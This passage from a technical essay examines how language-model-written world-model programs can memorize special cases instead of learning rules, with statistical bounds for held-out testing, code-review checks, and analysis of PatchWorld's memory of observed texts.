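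The same thing can happen in the grid world. S gets 19 of the 20 new transitions right. If we show the language model the one S missed, it can add a seventh special case that brings the score to 20. S would still get all 15 blocked moves in the new layout wrong. After the repair, the 20 transitions are part of the log and no longer serve as a test.

Held-out data also stop being a fair test once they are used to choose between programs, even if the writer never sees them. Suppose ten programs each mispredict 10 per cent of moves, and their mistakes are unrelated. Each has a 12 per cent chance of getting 20 held-out moves right, so the chance that at least one does is 73 per cent. A developer who keeps that program and reports its perfect score would overstate its accuracy, which is still 90 per cent.

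Dong and colleagues select the candidate program with the highest accuracy on held-out replay data. They also use held-out accuracy to choose how many frames each prediction spans. *VisualPatchWorld* fits each program several times from different starting values and keeps the fit with the smallest held-out error. These are sensible uses of validation data, but the scores used to make these choices cannot also serve as the final test.

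We can calculate how much each kind of use costs. Let N be the number of independent play-throughs in the test, and let the error be the chance that a new play-through from the same source includes a misprediction. If the program passes all N, then with 95 per cent confidence its error is at most:

- ln(20) / N, if the developer fixed the program before collecting the test data.
- (ln k + ln(20)) / N, if up to k programs took the test in turn and their writer learned only whether each had passed.
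- ((L + 1) ln 2 + ln(20)) / N, if the writer could see the test data and the program has at most L bits.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* derives the first and third bounds for functions that reconstruct hidden information, such as an opponent's cards. The same proof works for transitions. The second bound follows by adding up the risk over k programs. The third bound is the Occam bound applied to play-throughs instead of transitions.

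To keep the error below 5 per cent, a fresh test needs 60 play-throughs. Testing 28 programs in turn raises this to 127. If the program's writer has seen the test data, the bound requires about 139,000 for a typical synthesized program, which the paper puts at about 10,000 bits. The fresh test needs no assumption about the program's length, so it works equally well for a program made up of special cases. Collecting 60 new play-throughs after the last repair is therefore much less work than reasoning about reused data.

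An agent that is still playing gets fresh test data with every step. It can predict each step with its current code and, before making any repair, record whether the prediction was correct. The first few steps of a new level are especially useful because the code was written without any data from that layout.

### The chance of missing a rare rule

Passing sixty fresh play-throughs limits the overall error to 5 per cent, but an important rule can come up in fewer than 5 per cent of play-throughs. In the chess variant, for example, the piece-count rule decides few random games but about half of competent ones.

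Suppose a rule affects a random play-through with probability r. One play-through misses it with probability 1 − r. If the N play-throughs are independent, the probability that all of them miss it is

(1 − r) × (1 − r) × … × (1 − r) = (1 − r)^N.

In 3,000 random games, the piece-count rule decided 76, a rate of r = 0.0253. A test of 40 games then has a 36 per cent chance of containing no example of the rule. To bring this chance below 5 per cent, the number of test games N must be at least ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 0.0253), or 117 games. For small r, 3/r is a good approximation of this minimum.

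The paper made the rule rarer or more common by changing the number of moves after which a game ends.

| Move limit | Random games decided by the rule | Chance that 40 games all miss it | Games needed for a chance below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10.7% | 1% | 27 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 36% | 117 |
| 140 | 0.7% | 77% | about 450 |

N is the number of independent play-throughs, whatever their length. Forty random games of the basic chess variant, at an average of 32 moves, contain about 1,300 transitions but give the rule only 40 chances to appear. Replaying the same 40 games after each repair doesn't increase N. Similarly, transitions from a single new layout count as one draw, however many there are. If one layout in ten has a one-way door, a developer needs 29 new layouts to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a door.

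Actual synthesis runs behaved as the formula predicts. GPT-5.4 mini wrote 20 programs from instructions that omitted the rule. In ten runs, the test games included an example of the rule, and no program passed. In the other ten, the games contained no example, and nine programs passed. The tenth failed because of other mistakes. With 40 games per run, the formula predicts about seven runs without an example, so ten is within the range of chance.

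### What the missing rule costs

To measure the harm, the paper compared two hand-written programs that differed only in the piece-count rule. As in the repair experiments, the search played against an opponent with the true rules. It won 0.495 of the points with the correct program and 0.404 without the rule, a difference of 0.091 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.065 to 0.117). The estimate comes from 4,800 games over 20 random seeds, and the interval treats each seed as one observation.

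The nine synthesized programs that passed their test won 0.345 of the points, 0.154 less than the correct program on the same seeds. Other mistakes in their code may account for some of this gap. Programs synthesized from the complete rules scored only 0.024 less than the correct program. These larger experiments are a better guide than the 0.28 share in the earlier table of repair attempts, which came from one program and a few dozen games.

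Multiplying the two factors gives the average harm from an acceptance test that can miss the rule. With 40 games it is 0.36 × 0.091, or about 0.033 of the points per game. With 117 games it is less than 0.005. This assumes that a program is rejected or corrected whenever the test includes the rule.

State accuracy hardly reflects the loss. The programs without the rule agreed with the true game on more than 98 per cent of the states the search visited, because the rule applies only at the end of a game. They would have scored zero on a test limited to games that reach the move limit with unequal pieces.

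### From missing rules to special-cased ones

The formula describes a program that lacks a rule altogether. A program with special cases gives the right answer in some of the situations where the rule applies, so the test can catch it only in the others. We therefore replace r with r′, the probability that a play-through includes a situation where the rule applies and no special case covers it. Since r′ can't be larger than r, adding a correct special case never makes the program easier to catch.

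The grid world illustrates this with single transitions instead of play-throughs. Suppose we draw held-out transitions at random, with repeats allowed, from the 256 in the plain layout.

| Blocked moves covered by special cases | Chance that one draw exposes the program | Chance of passing 20 draws | Draws needed for a chance below 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 7% | 23 |
| 6, as in S | 10.2% | 12% | 28 |
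| 16 | 6.3% | 28% | 47 |
| All 32 | 0% | 100% | No number is enough |

Counterexample-guided repair moves a program down this table, one special case at a time. At the bottom, the program predicts every transition in the plain layout correctly, so more testing there cannot reveal the special cases. In a layout with interior walls, the special cases cover few of the blocked moves, so r′ is close to r again. This is the main reason to hold out whole layouts when special-casing is a concern.

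In the chess variant, a special case that names a full arrangement of pieces would rarely apply to a new game, because few games end in exactly that position. A program with 54 such branches would therefore have nearly the same r′ as one without the rule. We would expect it to need about the same number of games (117) and lose about the same share of the points (0.091). The paper didn't measure this, since none of its programs contained special cases for the rule.

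The paper also proves an upper limit on the loss in score. If the search runs once with a wrong program and once with a correct one, using identical random numbers, both runs get the same answers and make the same moves until they query a state where the programs differ. The difference in score therefore can't exceed the probability that the search queries such a state during a game. Correct special cases can lower this limit by shrinking the set of states where the program is wrong. But a special case with too broad a condition, such as one that checks the position and ignores the walls, adds new states to that set.

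Competent play can expose a rare rule much faster than random play. If the piece-count rule decides about half of competent games, the chance that five such games all miss it is about 3 per cent, whereas it takes 117 random games to reduce that chance to 5 per cent. The paper's test of this idea used Beacon, a small game with hidden information built for the purpose. A flawed function passed all 8,156 checks in 2,000 random play-throughs, but the agent using it lost every game. Replacing one of those play-throughs with a game played by a planner that knew the true rules exposed four mismatches.

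Only someone who already has the true rules can use such a planner. Otherwise the agent has to plan with its own program, which can hide some of the program's errors. If the program predicts that a wall is open, the agent walks into the wall and discovers the mistake. But the agent may never discover that a special case wrongly treats an open cell as blocked, because it plans around the cell. Random play-throughs are still useful for finding this second kind of error.

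A simulator that can return to a saved state also lets researchers test the actions that a planner rejects. From each state that the planner reaches, Dong and colleagues run every candidate action in both the program and the real Atari game. They report accuracy separately for the chosen actions and for all candidates. The score on all candidates would include the error when the program wrongly treats a cell as blocked, which the score on chosen actions would miss. On Montezuma's Revenge, their program predicted the exact position after the chosen action 48.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.3 per cent for *PoE-World* under the same planner.

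## What should a reviewer look for in the code?

Held-out transitions can show that a program mispredicts, but they don't identify the lines at fault. If the held-out data resemble the log, a program full of special cases may pass anyway. A reviewer who reads the code can find both kinds of problem. The review needs the program, the log and, ideally, a copy of the program from each repair round. It has six steps:

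1. List every literal value in the conditions and in the returned values, and ask where each one came from.
2. Count the support of each branch and flag those that explain only one or two logged transitions.
3. Delete each flagged branch and rerun the log.
4. Plot the number of branches against the number of repair rounds and the size of the log.
5. Search for stored tables, coordinates, step numbers, level identifiers and catch-all exception handlers.
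6. Shift or rename the objects in a state and check that the prediction changes to match.

Only the last step is supported by measurements, and these are indirect. In the scaled-up probes of Schwoebel and colleagues, the program written from the rules passed and the memorizer failed. The other steps are ordinary debugging practice, and no experiment described here has counted how many special cases they find or how many good rules they flag by mistake.

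### Literals

A literal is a value written directly in the code, such as 4 or "left". Python can list the literals in a program's conditions using its own syntax-tree module:

```python
import ast

def literals_in_conditions(source):
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, ast.If):
            found = [c.value for c in ast.walk(node.test)
                     if isinstance(c, ast.Constant)]
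            if found:
                yield node.lineno, found
```

For program S, this yields six entries. The first is `(3, ['left', 1, 4])`, where 3 is the line number. For R it yields nothing, because the condition `new in walls` contains only variables.

The reviewer then asks whether each value belongs to the environment's vocabulary or comes from the log. The action names in S belong to the vocabulary because the agent has to choose among them. The twelve coordinates come from the log, because no description of the grid world would mention the cell (1, 4).

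Some numbers are part of the true rules. For example, the chess variant ends after 100 moves, so a correct program has to contain that number. A reviewer who is unsure whether a number is one of these can look for it in the task description or ask whether it would change in another layout.

A list of words that the environment really uses can also be incomplete. The program that Bai and colleagues print for the science simulator SciWorld repeats a list of nine room names in three places and uses it to check whether an action such as "look at kitchen" refers to a room. If the agent looked at a tenth room called "laundry", the program would predict the reply "a laundry", as if the room were an object. Another part of the program reads room names from the text, so it could have collected them instead of storing a list.

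### Support and deletion

A reviewer can quickly find an upper limit on a branch's support by counting the distinct logged transitions that satisfy its condition. For each of S's six special cases, the count is one. Repeated transitions count only once. If every run began at (1, 4) with an attempt to go left, the log could contain 50 copies of that step, and counting them all would make the special case seem well supported.

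The limit of one or two transitions suits the grid world, where the wall rule takes fewer bits than special cases once there are at least three blocked moves. An environment with more complicated rules may need a higher limit.

A reviewer can find a branch's exact support by deleting it and rescoring the program. Without its first special case, S scores 39 instead of 40 because it gets the attempt to go left from (1, 4) wrong. Without all six special cases, it scores 34. In each of the six failures, the agent is in front of a wall and stays where it is. The reviewer can send these six transitions back to the language model together and ask for one rule that covers them.

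A reviewer can also use deletion to find branches that a later repair has made redundant. Suppose a repair added the wall rule to S and kept the special cases. The reviewer could delete any or all of the six special cases without lowering the score. But deleting only the wall rule wouldn't lower the score either, because the special cases still cover every blocked move in the log. The reviewer should therefore delete the narrowest branches first.

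Low support doesn't prove memorization, since the wall rule would also have a support of one if the log contained only one blocked move. The wall rule differs from a special case in how many situations satisfy its condition. Of the 256 combinations of position and action in the plain layout, 32 satisfy the wall rule's condition and only one satisfies a special case's.

### Branch growth

A program made of rules stops growing once it contains the environment's rules, but a program made of special cases keeps growing as the log gets longer. The table shows this for the plain layout, assuming that repair adds one special case for each blocked move.

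| Distinct transitions in the log | Blocked moves | Special cases needed | Wall rules needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| 128 | about 16 | about 16 | 1 |
| 256 | 32 | 32 | 1 |

The number of special cases stops at 32 because the layout has no more blocked moves, so a flat curve is reassuring only if new layouts are still entering the log. A rising curve doesn't always mean overfitting, because later levels of a game often introduce new mechanics that each need a branch. The reviewer should compare the number of branches with the number of kinds of event in the log.

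The log stays the same size during repair, and the useful measure is the number of mismatches each new branch removes. Each special case in S removed one mismatch, while the wall rule would have removed six.

Bai and colleagues report that repair removed almost all the errors from the SciWorld program over seven attempted rounds, but very few from the Wordle program over eight. Wordle may just be hard to predict, but the small improvement is a reason to read its program closely. We don't know how the number of branches changed in either program.

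### Tables, step numbers and catch-all handlers

The script above finds the coordinates in S but nothing in the lookup table T, because T has no `if` statement. The reviewer has to look separately for large dictionaries, long strings and code that opens files. Conditions on a step number, such as `step == 17`, nearly always come from the log unless the environment has a clock. A level number is normal in code that loads a layout, but suspicious if it changes how objects move.

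A catch-all exception handler is harder to judge:

```python
try:
    return step(state, action)
except Exception:
    return state
```

If the inner function crashes, the exception handler predicts that nothing happened. This prediction is correct for every blocked or invalid action, so a program can reproduce many transitions without containing the rule that governs them. The reviewer can remove the handler and count the logged transitions on which the program now crashes.

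The acceptance test can encourage such handlers. In the later version of PatchWorld, Bai and colleagues score a program by summing 1 + σ/4 over its errors, where σ ranks error types by severity and a lower total is better. Crashes count as more severe than wrong text. A patch that replaces a crash with wrong text therefore improves the score, even though the program predicts no more transitions correctly.

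A default reply has the same effect. When an action has no branch, the SciWorld program returns "You perform the action:" followed by the action's name. A comment beside this line describes the reply as "a generic but non-empty response".

### Shifting and renaming

If an environment treats all positions alike, moving everything in a state by the same distance should move the prediction by that distance too:

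f(shift(s), a) = shift(f(s, a)).

Suppose we add 20 to every coordinate in the 40 logged transitions, including the wall coordinates. The table also includes the program that stops the agent at any cell with a coordinate of 0 or 9.

| Program | Score on the log | Score after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| R | 40 | 40 |
| Stops at coordinates 0 and 9 | 40 | 34 |
| S | 40 | 34 |
| T | 40 | 0 |

S now lets the agent walk through the wall in all six blocked moves. The test also exposes the program with the wrong general rule. A reviewer who checked only low-support branches would miss that rule because its condition covers every blocked move.

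The expected answers come from the log, so this test doesn't require the environment or its true rules. But it is only valid if the assumption about positions holds. In a game where the bottom row of the screen is always deadly, code that implements the true dynamics would fail the test.

In a text environment, the reviewer can rename objects instead, for instance by changing "mug 1" to "mug 7" throughout. The new name must keep the object's type, because turning a mug into a knife might change the correct prediction.

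### Two published programs

The appendix to PatchWorld prints one program for each environment. From this code, a reviewer can check literals, stored tables and the effect of renaming. Checking support, deletion and growth would require the logs and the intermediate versions of the programs. We can trace two of the programs by hand.

The maze program has no special cases. Its conditions contain the four actions, the four possible wall directions, and phrases from the game's text. It reads the agent's coordinates from the text and adds or subtracts one, so if we add five to every coordinate, the prediction moves by five.

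But the printed program has no rule for updating the list of nearby walls when the agent moves, and none for predicting the message "Success". In the example that Bai and colleagues use to illustrate repair, the agent stands at (1, 2) with walls above and below, then moves right to (1, 3), where the only wall is above. The program predicts the new position correctly but still lists both old walls. It doesn't contain the lines that the example patch changes, so the program and the patch may come from different runs.

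To predict the walls correctly, the program would have to remember what the agent saw in each cell. If the maze never changes, even a stored map of its walls might be a legitimate exception.

The WebShop program, which simulates an online shop, contains a memorized page. When the agent clicks "Buy Now", the program returns fixed text that includes the product code B09P8D2Q1Q and a score of 1.0, the maximum. The chosen product's code is available in `selected_item`, but the line that returns the page doesn't use it, so the prediction stays the same if the agent buys a different product.

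The support and deletion checks would probably not reveal the problem with this page, because its condition applies to every purchase and most of its text is correct for any purchase. Only the product code and the score are copied, so the list of literals should include returned values as well as conditions.

The program has other faults:

- Two branches print the heading for page 2 of the search results, but neither can run after a click on "Next", because an earlier condition already covers that case. The program prints the heading for page 1 instead. Deleting the two branches would leave those predictions unchanged.
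- To recognise a click on a product, the program checks whether the action contains a capital B, as the shop's product codes do. It then excludes four button labels by name, two of which contain no capital B. An option called "Blue" would count as a product.
- It recognises five kinds of product option, including size and colour. These names are vocabulary, but the list may cover only the products in the log.

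A planner that compares two purchases with this program gets the same perfect score for both. This may have done little harm in practice. Bai and colleagues report that an agent planning with PatchWorld's program succeeded in 58.5 per cent of shopping tasks, compared with 56.0 per cent for an agent without a world model. A later version of the paper prints the same stored page.

### What standard metrics catch

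Some of the automatic measures that software teams already use for code quality react to special cases. Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a function plus one. A "magic number" is an unnamed numeric constant. The table applies both ideas to the grid programs, including S2, the version of S that puts its six special cases into one set. The last column gives the description length in the code for grid worlds used earlier.

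| Program | Cyclomatic complexity | Numbers in conditions | Description length (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 0 | 45 |
| S | 7 | 12 | 90 |
| S2 | 2 | 12 | 90 |
| T | 1 | 0 | 632 |

Cyclomatic complexity catches S but rates the lookup table as the simplest program. Counting numbers in conditions catches S and S2 but misses T. A checker that counts all unnamed numbers would find those in T's table, but a programmer can pass it by naming each number. A constant called `LEFT_STOP` with the value (1, 4) is as much a special case as the bare coordinates. Magic-number checks also miss memorized text, such as the product code in the WebShop program.

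Duplicate-code detectors look for repeated passages. One that ignores the values in a line would report S as the same line written six times, if it reports passages that short. It would also report SciWorld's three lists of rooms, which are a maintenance problem but not a memorized answer. None of these metrics uses the log, so they cannot distinguish a rare rule from a special case.

### Automatic reviewers

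Measurements from related tasks suggest how much automatic review can catch, although they don't count memorized transitions. Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues studied errors in code that language models had written with software libraries (*An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation*, 2026). Static analysis tools, which examine code without running it, found 16 to 70 per cent of all errors, depending on the model and the dataset. The researchers estimated from a manual analysis that even an ideal static method could find at most 48.5 to 77 per cent. Special cases are probably harder to find this way, because a call to a function that doesn't exist is wrong in any program, while S's branches are valid Python and also true.

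Language models can also review code, but they sometimes accept incorrect code and reject correct code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) asked eight models whether code was correct and found that they were more likely to overestimate code written by language models than code written by people. When they accepted incorrect code, the most common reason, in 37 per cent of cases, was that they had overlooked wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the task description had explicitly requested.

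In a few cases, a model seemed to be mistaken when it rejected code that passed its tests, but the code was in fact wrong. A reviewer of world-model code has to find this kind of program.

False alarms are the other problem. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) tested language-model agents that searched code for security flaws. The agents reported many harmless lines, including `calendar.MONDAY`, a standard Python constant that they mistook for a hard-coded secret. The first step of the review tries to resolve the same confusion between vocabulary and copied data. Only one researcher produced the test results, so the error rates are less certain than the examples.

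When most branches are sound, even a modest rate of false alarms can make most of a reviewer's flags wrong. Suppose 20 of a program's 400 branches are special cases, and a reviewer flags 80 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the others. The reviewer would flag 16 special cases and 38 sound branches, so only about 30 per cent of the flags would be right.

A developer could measure these rates by replacing some rules in correct programs with special cases and giving the reviewer both versions. The detection rate is the share of planted special cases that the reviewer finds, and the false positive rate is the share of good branches that it flags.

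### How a review can miss a special case

A name or comment can mislead a reviewer. Bai and colleagues describe their first published Wordle program as "constraint-solving", and it does narrow down a list of words using the game's feedback. But it also sets the hidden word to "frame" at the start of every game, with the comment "Fixed target for consistent testing". The list is a stored set of 110 words, including "always", which has six letters.

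The later version of the paper replaces this program with one that, according to its caption, has no hardcoded target. The new program's function for checking whether a reply is consistent with earlier guesses always returns True. When the program cannot work out a reply, it predicts "b b b b b", which means that none of the guessed letters is in the word. This constant answer has a token F1 of 0.6 against a reply with three b's.

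Comments can also hide a missing rule. In the program for BabyAI, a grid world described in text, the branch for moving forward does nothing, with a comment saying that movement doesn't change object positions. The program stores each object's distance from the agent in steps, which does change when the agent moves, so the comment would be correct only for positions on a map. PatchWorld's score for this environment was 0.85, the highest of the seven, so word overlap apparently penalises the mistake very little. A reviewer who reads only names and comments would accept both programs. Shifting and renaming don't depend on names or comments, and the reviewer can also delete all comments before reading the code.

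The second way is to move the table out of the code under review. If T loaded its 40 entries from a file, the remaining program would be one short function with no suspicious literals. The program may also be spread over several files. Rodionov gives his agents separate files for the dynamics, for reading and drawing the state, and for planning, and any of them can contain a special case. The reviewer should search for every file the program opens, then run the program on the log with no access to the recorded data.

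The code may be too long to read in full, as with the 4,000 lines of *PoE-World*. The reviewer can then sort the branches by support and start with the lowest, which are the most suspicious. If the log is missing, the reviewer can read a random sample of branches instead. If one branch in ten is a special case, a sample of 29 will usually include at least one, though the reviewer still has to recognise it.

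When nobody can read all of the code, checks during use can catch some of the errors that the review misses. Rodionov provides a program that carries out each planned action in both the model and the real game, compares the two screens, and stops at the first difference. The agent is supposed to use this program but can bypass it, because the agent also has direct access to the game. The comparison also misses errors in states that the plan doesn't reach.

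## When is a special case the right thing to write?

Some special cases describe the environment correctly. A game may contain one door that never opens, or a single level in which gravity points upwards, and no general rule would predict either. Exact wording can also require a special case. The mechanics of a crafting game don't imply that an empty inventory produces the text "Inventory: You are not carrying anything.", so a program must contain this text to predict it. Developers therefore need a way to tell these exceptions from special cases that stand in for a missing rule.

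### What an exception has to save

Description length supplies a test: keep an exception if it takes fewer bits than the corrections for the errors it removes.

Suppose a grid world has 20 doors, and the program has a rule that a door opens when the agent walks into it. In a log of 1,000 transitions, one door stayed shut whenever the agent walked into it. Without an exception for that door, each failed attempt needs a 13-bit correction, with 10 bits to identify the transition and 3 for the outcome.

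We can measure the exception in bits with a method from *What is Normal, What is Strange, and What is Missing* (2020), which finds rules in large collections of linked facts. The method encodes how many exceptions a rule has, then which of the rule's cases they are. For one exception among 20 doors, this takes 4.3 + 4.3 = 8.6 bits. The branch also needs "if" and "stay" at 5 bits each, which brings the total to 18.6 bits. It takes two failed attempts to justify the exception.

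If several doors stay shut, one rule may explain them all. Suppose they are all red, and the language has one 5-bit block for a door's colour and another for "red". The table gives the total bits when the agent has tried each of these doors twice.

| Doors that stayed shut | Corrections only | List of exceptions | Rule about red doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 | 18.6 | 20 |
| 2 | 52 | 21.9 | 20 |
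| 5 | 130 | 28.2 | 20 |

With one door, the exception is only 1.4 bits shorter than the rule, which is too small a difference to decide between them. An agent that can still act should try another red door.

An exception needs more evidence when failures can happen at random. If one attempt in ten fails at random, a program that includes this chance needs only 3.3 bits to encode each failure. The exception then saves more bits than it adds only after six failures at the same door.

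A branch that names an observed value can still pass the test, because the test compares the bits a branch saves with the bits it takes to write. A branch for level 3 that corrects 50 predictions saves far more bits than it takes to write. The inventory message has 41 characters, or 328 bits at 8 bits per character, and storing it gives a net saving the second time the text appears.

Some versions of the test would not work for exact replay. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) describes a system that multiplies the prediction error by a factor λ, greater than 1, for each step in a program. It then picks the program length with the smallest product, so an extra step has to cut the error by more than a factor of λ. A special case that removes the last error in a log makes the product zero, so it would pass this test however long the program was.

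### An exception or the first sign of a rule

The choice also depends on how much use a rule would get. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a small artificial task with 16 inputs in a row, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner starts with threshold rules, which give label 1 to every input from some position upwards. Eight per cent of the labels are flipped at random. An unexpected label may come from a random flip, an exception at one input, a change of threshold, or a true rule that is an interval, with label 1 only between two positions.

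In one example, 16 observations fit a threshold at 4 except for two labels at input 15, and the learner has never seen input 16. Given these data, the probability of an interval rule is 0.71 and that of an exception is 0.21. Both explain the observations but predict different labels for input 16.

Even though the rule is more probable, recording the exception can be the better choice. In this task, the learner pays a price c_p to record an exception and a higher price c_E to search the richer set of rules. Searching beats recording when

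n × q × H > c_E − c_p,

where n is the number of inputs that the rule covers and the recorded exceptions don't, q is the expected loss per step from each of them, and H is the number of steps left. For the doors, n is the number of red doors the agent has not tried. If there are none, the special case is the right choice. It may also be right on the last level of a game, where H is small.

The number of anomalies matters only through its effect on the region they imply. Li and colleagues found that when two anomalous inputs were at the ends of a region, the search was worth up to 0.14 per remaining step if the region had two inputs, and 0.68 if it had five.

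Waiting can be better than either choice. In the example above, at one setting of price and horizon, waiting is best if the next input will be 16, because its label will help separate the two explanations. Waiting has no value if the next input will be 2, because all explanations agree there.

Language models handled this decision badly. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters made the same choice regardless of the history, even when their predicted labels had shifted towards the interval rule. When the prompt stated what the search would gain, the three models that could reason at length weighed this gain against the price and the remaining steps. The experiment did not include the larger models that write world-model code, and those may do better.

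### PatchWorld's memory of observed texts

The main experiment on memorized cases in world-model code compares two variants of the PatchWorld system. One uses only the program that the language model wrote, and the other adds a memory of texts from the training episodes.

To build the memory, Bai and colleagues form a key from the observation and action in each training transition, in lower case and with extra spaces removed. They keep a key only if the same next text always followed it. When a new transition matches a key, the system returns the stored text. Otherwise, the program predicts the text. In both cases, the program updates its record of the hidden state.

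The table gives the results for the same language model, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Coverage is the share of test transitions that match a key. AlfWorld is the household simulator, and TextCraft is a crafting game.

| Environment | Coverage | Token F1, rules only | Token F1, with memory | Planning success, rules only | Planning success, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlfWorld | 20% | 0.36 | 0.70 | 6.0% | 5.5% |
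| BabyAI | 12% | 0.85 | 0.69 | 87.8% | 86.1% |
| Maze | 87% | 0.80 | 0.97 | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| SciWorld | 45% | 0.57 | 0.56 | 86.5% | 82.5% |
| TextCraft | 42% | 0.28 | 0.71 | 95.8% | 96.9% |
| WebShop | 0% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 58.5% | 56.0% |
| Wordle | 26% | 0.58 | 0.72 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Average | 33% | 0.57 | 0.69 | 76.4% | 72.9% |

The memory variant matched the text better on average but planned worse. Both variants beat the lookup table alone, which scored 0.32. The memory variant also did better on longer predictions, scoring 0.58 after five steps compared with 0.40 for the rules alone.

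The gap in planning is 3.5 points, which is larger than the usual variation between runs. Over five runs, the standard deviation was 0.8 points for the rules and 2.3 for the memory variant. But a single maze accounts for 2.4 of the 3.5 points, because the test set contains only six mazes and each environment counts equally. Failing that maze lowers the score in its environment from 100 to 83.3 per cent. In the other six environments, the percentages correspond to 16 fewer successes in about 1,070 episodes.

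The two variants probably also differ in their programs, not just in the memory, so some of the differences in the table probably come from the programs. In AlfWorld, stored texts contribute at most 0.18 to the average score, but the score rose by 0.34. In BabyAI, the stored texts are almost always right and cover 12 per cent of transitions, so adding them to the same program could hardly lower its score, but the score fell by 0.16.

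A cleaner comparison adds the same memory to programs from two other systems, WorldCoder and PoE-World, with another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Token F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.65 for WorldCoder and from 0.51 to 0.66 for PoE-World. Planning success went from 64.4 to 65.5 per cent for WorldCoder and from 69.3 to 68.3 per cent for PoE-World, and both changes are within the variation between runs. The planning scores without memory seem to come from programs that Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote, so they are only a rough baseline. Overall, there is good evidence that the memory improves the text and weak evidence that it harms planning.

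### Why a closer text match can lead to worse actions

A planner compares the predicted results of different actions. Words that appear in every prediction can make the predictions match the real text more closely, but they don't help the planner choose between actions.

Suppose an agent is looking for an apple, which is in drawer 2, while drawer 1 is empty. The real texts would be "You open the drawer 1. The drawer 1 is open. In it, you see nothing." and "You open the drawer 2. The drawer 2 is open. In it, you see a apple 1." Consider two world models:

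- The first always predicts the full sentences and an empty drawer. Its token F1 is 1.0 for drawer 1 and 0.88 for drawer 2.
- The second predicts "drawer 1 empty" and "apple 1 in drawer 2". Its token F1 is 0.22 and 0.45.

The first model matches the text far better, but only the second lets the planner determine which drawer to open. Bai and colleagues relate this to the value equivalence principle, under which two models can be equally good for planning even if they predict observations differently.

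Overlap scores can also mislead in environments where each step changes little, because copying the previous state already gives a good match (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *ScratchWorld*).

Results from other methods support the distinction. Word2World, a neural network that Bai and colleagues trained on the same episodes, had the best token F1 in the comparison (0.85), but its planning success was only 63.5 per cent, compared with 74.4 per cent for an agent with no world model. In AlfWorld, the memory variant had nearly twice the token F1 of the rules variant, but both succeeded in about 6 per cent of episodes, compared with 17.5 per cent for the agent with no world model. According to Bai and colleagues, the predicted texts in AlfWorld leave out objects, and the planner then overrides good default actions.

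Bai and colleagues also checked whether the memory made the planner's options look alike. At each step, the planner reads the predicted text for up to eight actions. These predictions were identical at 5.7 per cent of steps with the memory, compared with 6.4 per cent with the rules, and the memory's predictions differed slightly more from one another. They conclude that the differences the memory adds are not the ones that matter for choosing an action.

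The memory may also mix two styles of text, though they did not test this. It probably covers only some of the eight actions, so the planner compares full simulator messages for those with the program's shorter messages for the rest. A language model choosing between them could prefer an action because its description is more detailed.

In robot control, Bai and Xiong found that programs gave the largest planning gains where choosing the right form of the dynamics was essential. This also suggests that a planner depends more on the rules than on exact details.

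### Keeping memorized cases in a separate store

PatchWorld's memory suggests a way to write special cases when a program needs them. The developer puts them in a store with a clear label, outside the rules:

```python
def predict(state, action, use_store=True):
    if use_store and (state, action) in STORE:
        return STORE[(state, action)]
    return rules(state, action)
```

If memorized cases are kept in a separate store, a reviewer can see them all in one place and test the rules with the store switched off. A developer can use the store where exact wording matters and turn it off for planning. Rodionov's separate data structure for facts about one level is a similar idea.

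But a store can hide a missing rule. In the grid world, the program that always moves would score perfectly with a store of the six blocked moves, just as S does with its branches. If the store is active during repair, these six transitions never appear among the mismatches, so nothing prompts the language model to write the rule about walls.

In TextCraft, the memory probably made a poor program look adequate. PatchWorld's rules scored 0.28 alone and 0.71 with memory, but WorldCoder's program scored 0.88 with the same language model and no memory. PatchWorld's rules alone reached 0.93 when a different language model, Mimo-v2.5, wrote them, so compact code could predict most of the text. Among the errors that remained in the memory variant after repair, 47 per cent came from wrong state changes and 32 per cent from wrong wording.

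AlfWorld's published program has a similar gap. It records which objects the agent has seen on which piece of furniture. But when the agent goes to a piece of furniture, the program predicts only "You arrive at" and the furniture's name. A code comment reads "For simplicity, return a generic success message for now". A general rule that listed the recorded objects would improve these predictions and would also work in rooms the memory doesn't cover.

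Developers can reduce this risk by running repair with the store off, then adding entries only for the mismatches that remain. They can also report the score with and without the store. They should count entries by type of action as well. In the grid world, all six entries are failed moves, which suggests one missing rule.

The entries themselves should also pass the test for exceptions. PatchWorld requires that a key never had two different outcomes, but a key that occurred only once meets this condition automatically. Requiring at least two occurrences would shrink the store by removing entries that save no bits. It would probably also reduce coverage, though Bai and colleagues did not measure this.

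## Is special-cased code still readable?

Researchers often cite readability as a reason for writing world models as code. Khan and colleagues aim for models that humans can interpret, edit and verify, and Bai and colleagues call code world models "interpretable, exactly executable, and locally repairable". *Code World Model* describes rules written as code as "inspectable, testable, and revisable". Researchers had already made similar claims about programmatic policies, which are programs that choose an agent's actions. *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes driving programs for a car-racing simulator as "more easily interpreted than neural networks".

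The word "interpretable" covers several properties, and a program can have some without the others:

- The code that a person reads is the code that runs.
- A reader can understand each line.
- A person can hold the whole program in mind.
- A reader can predict what the program will return in a new state.
- A reader learns how the environment works.

### What survives in program S

The table applies these properties to two grid programs, R with its wall rule and S with its six special cases.

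| Property | R | S |
|---|---|---|
| The code that a person reads is what runs | Yes | Yes |
| A reader can understand each line | Yes | Yes |
| A person can hold the whole in mind | Yes | Yes with 6 special cases, unlikely with 32 |
| A reader can predict the program's answer | Yes | Yes, by checking every condition |
| A reader learns how the environment works | Yes | No |

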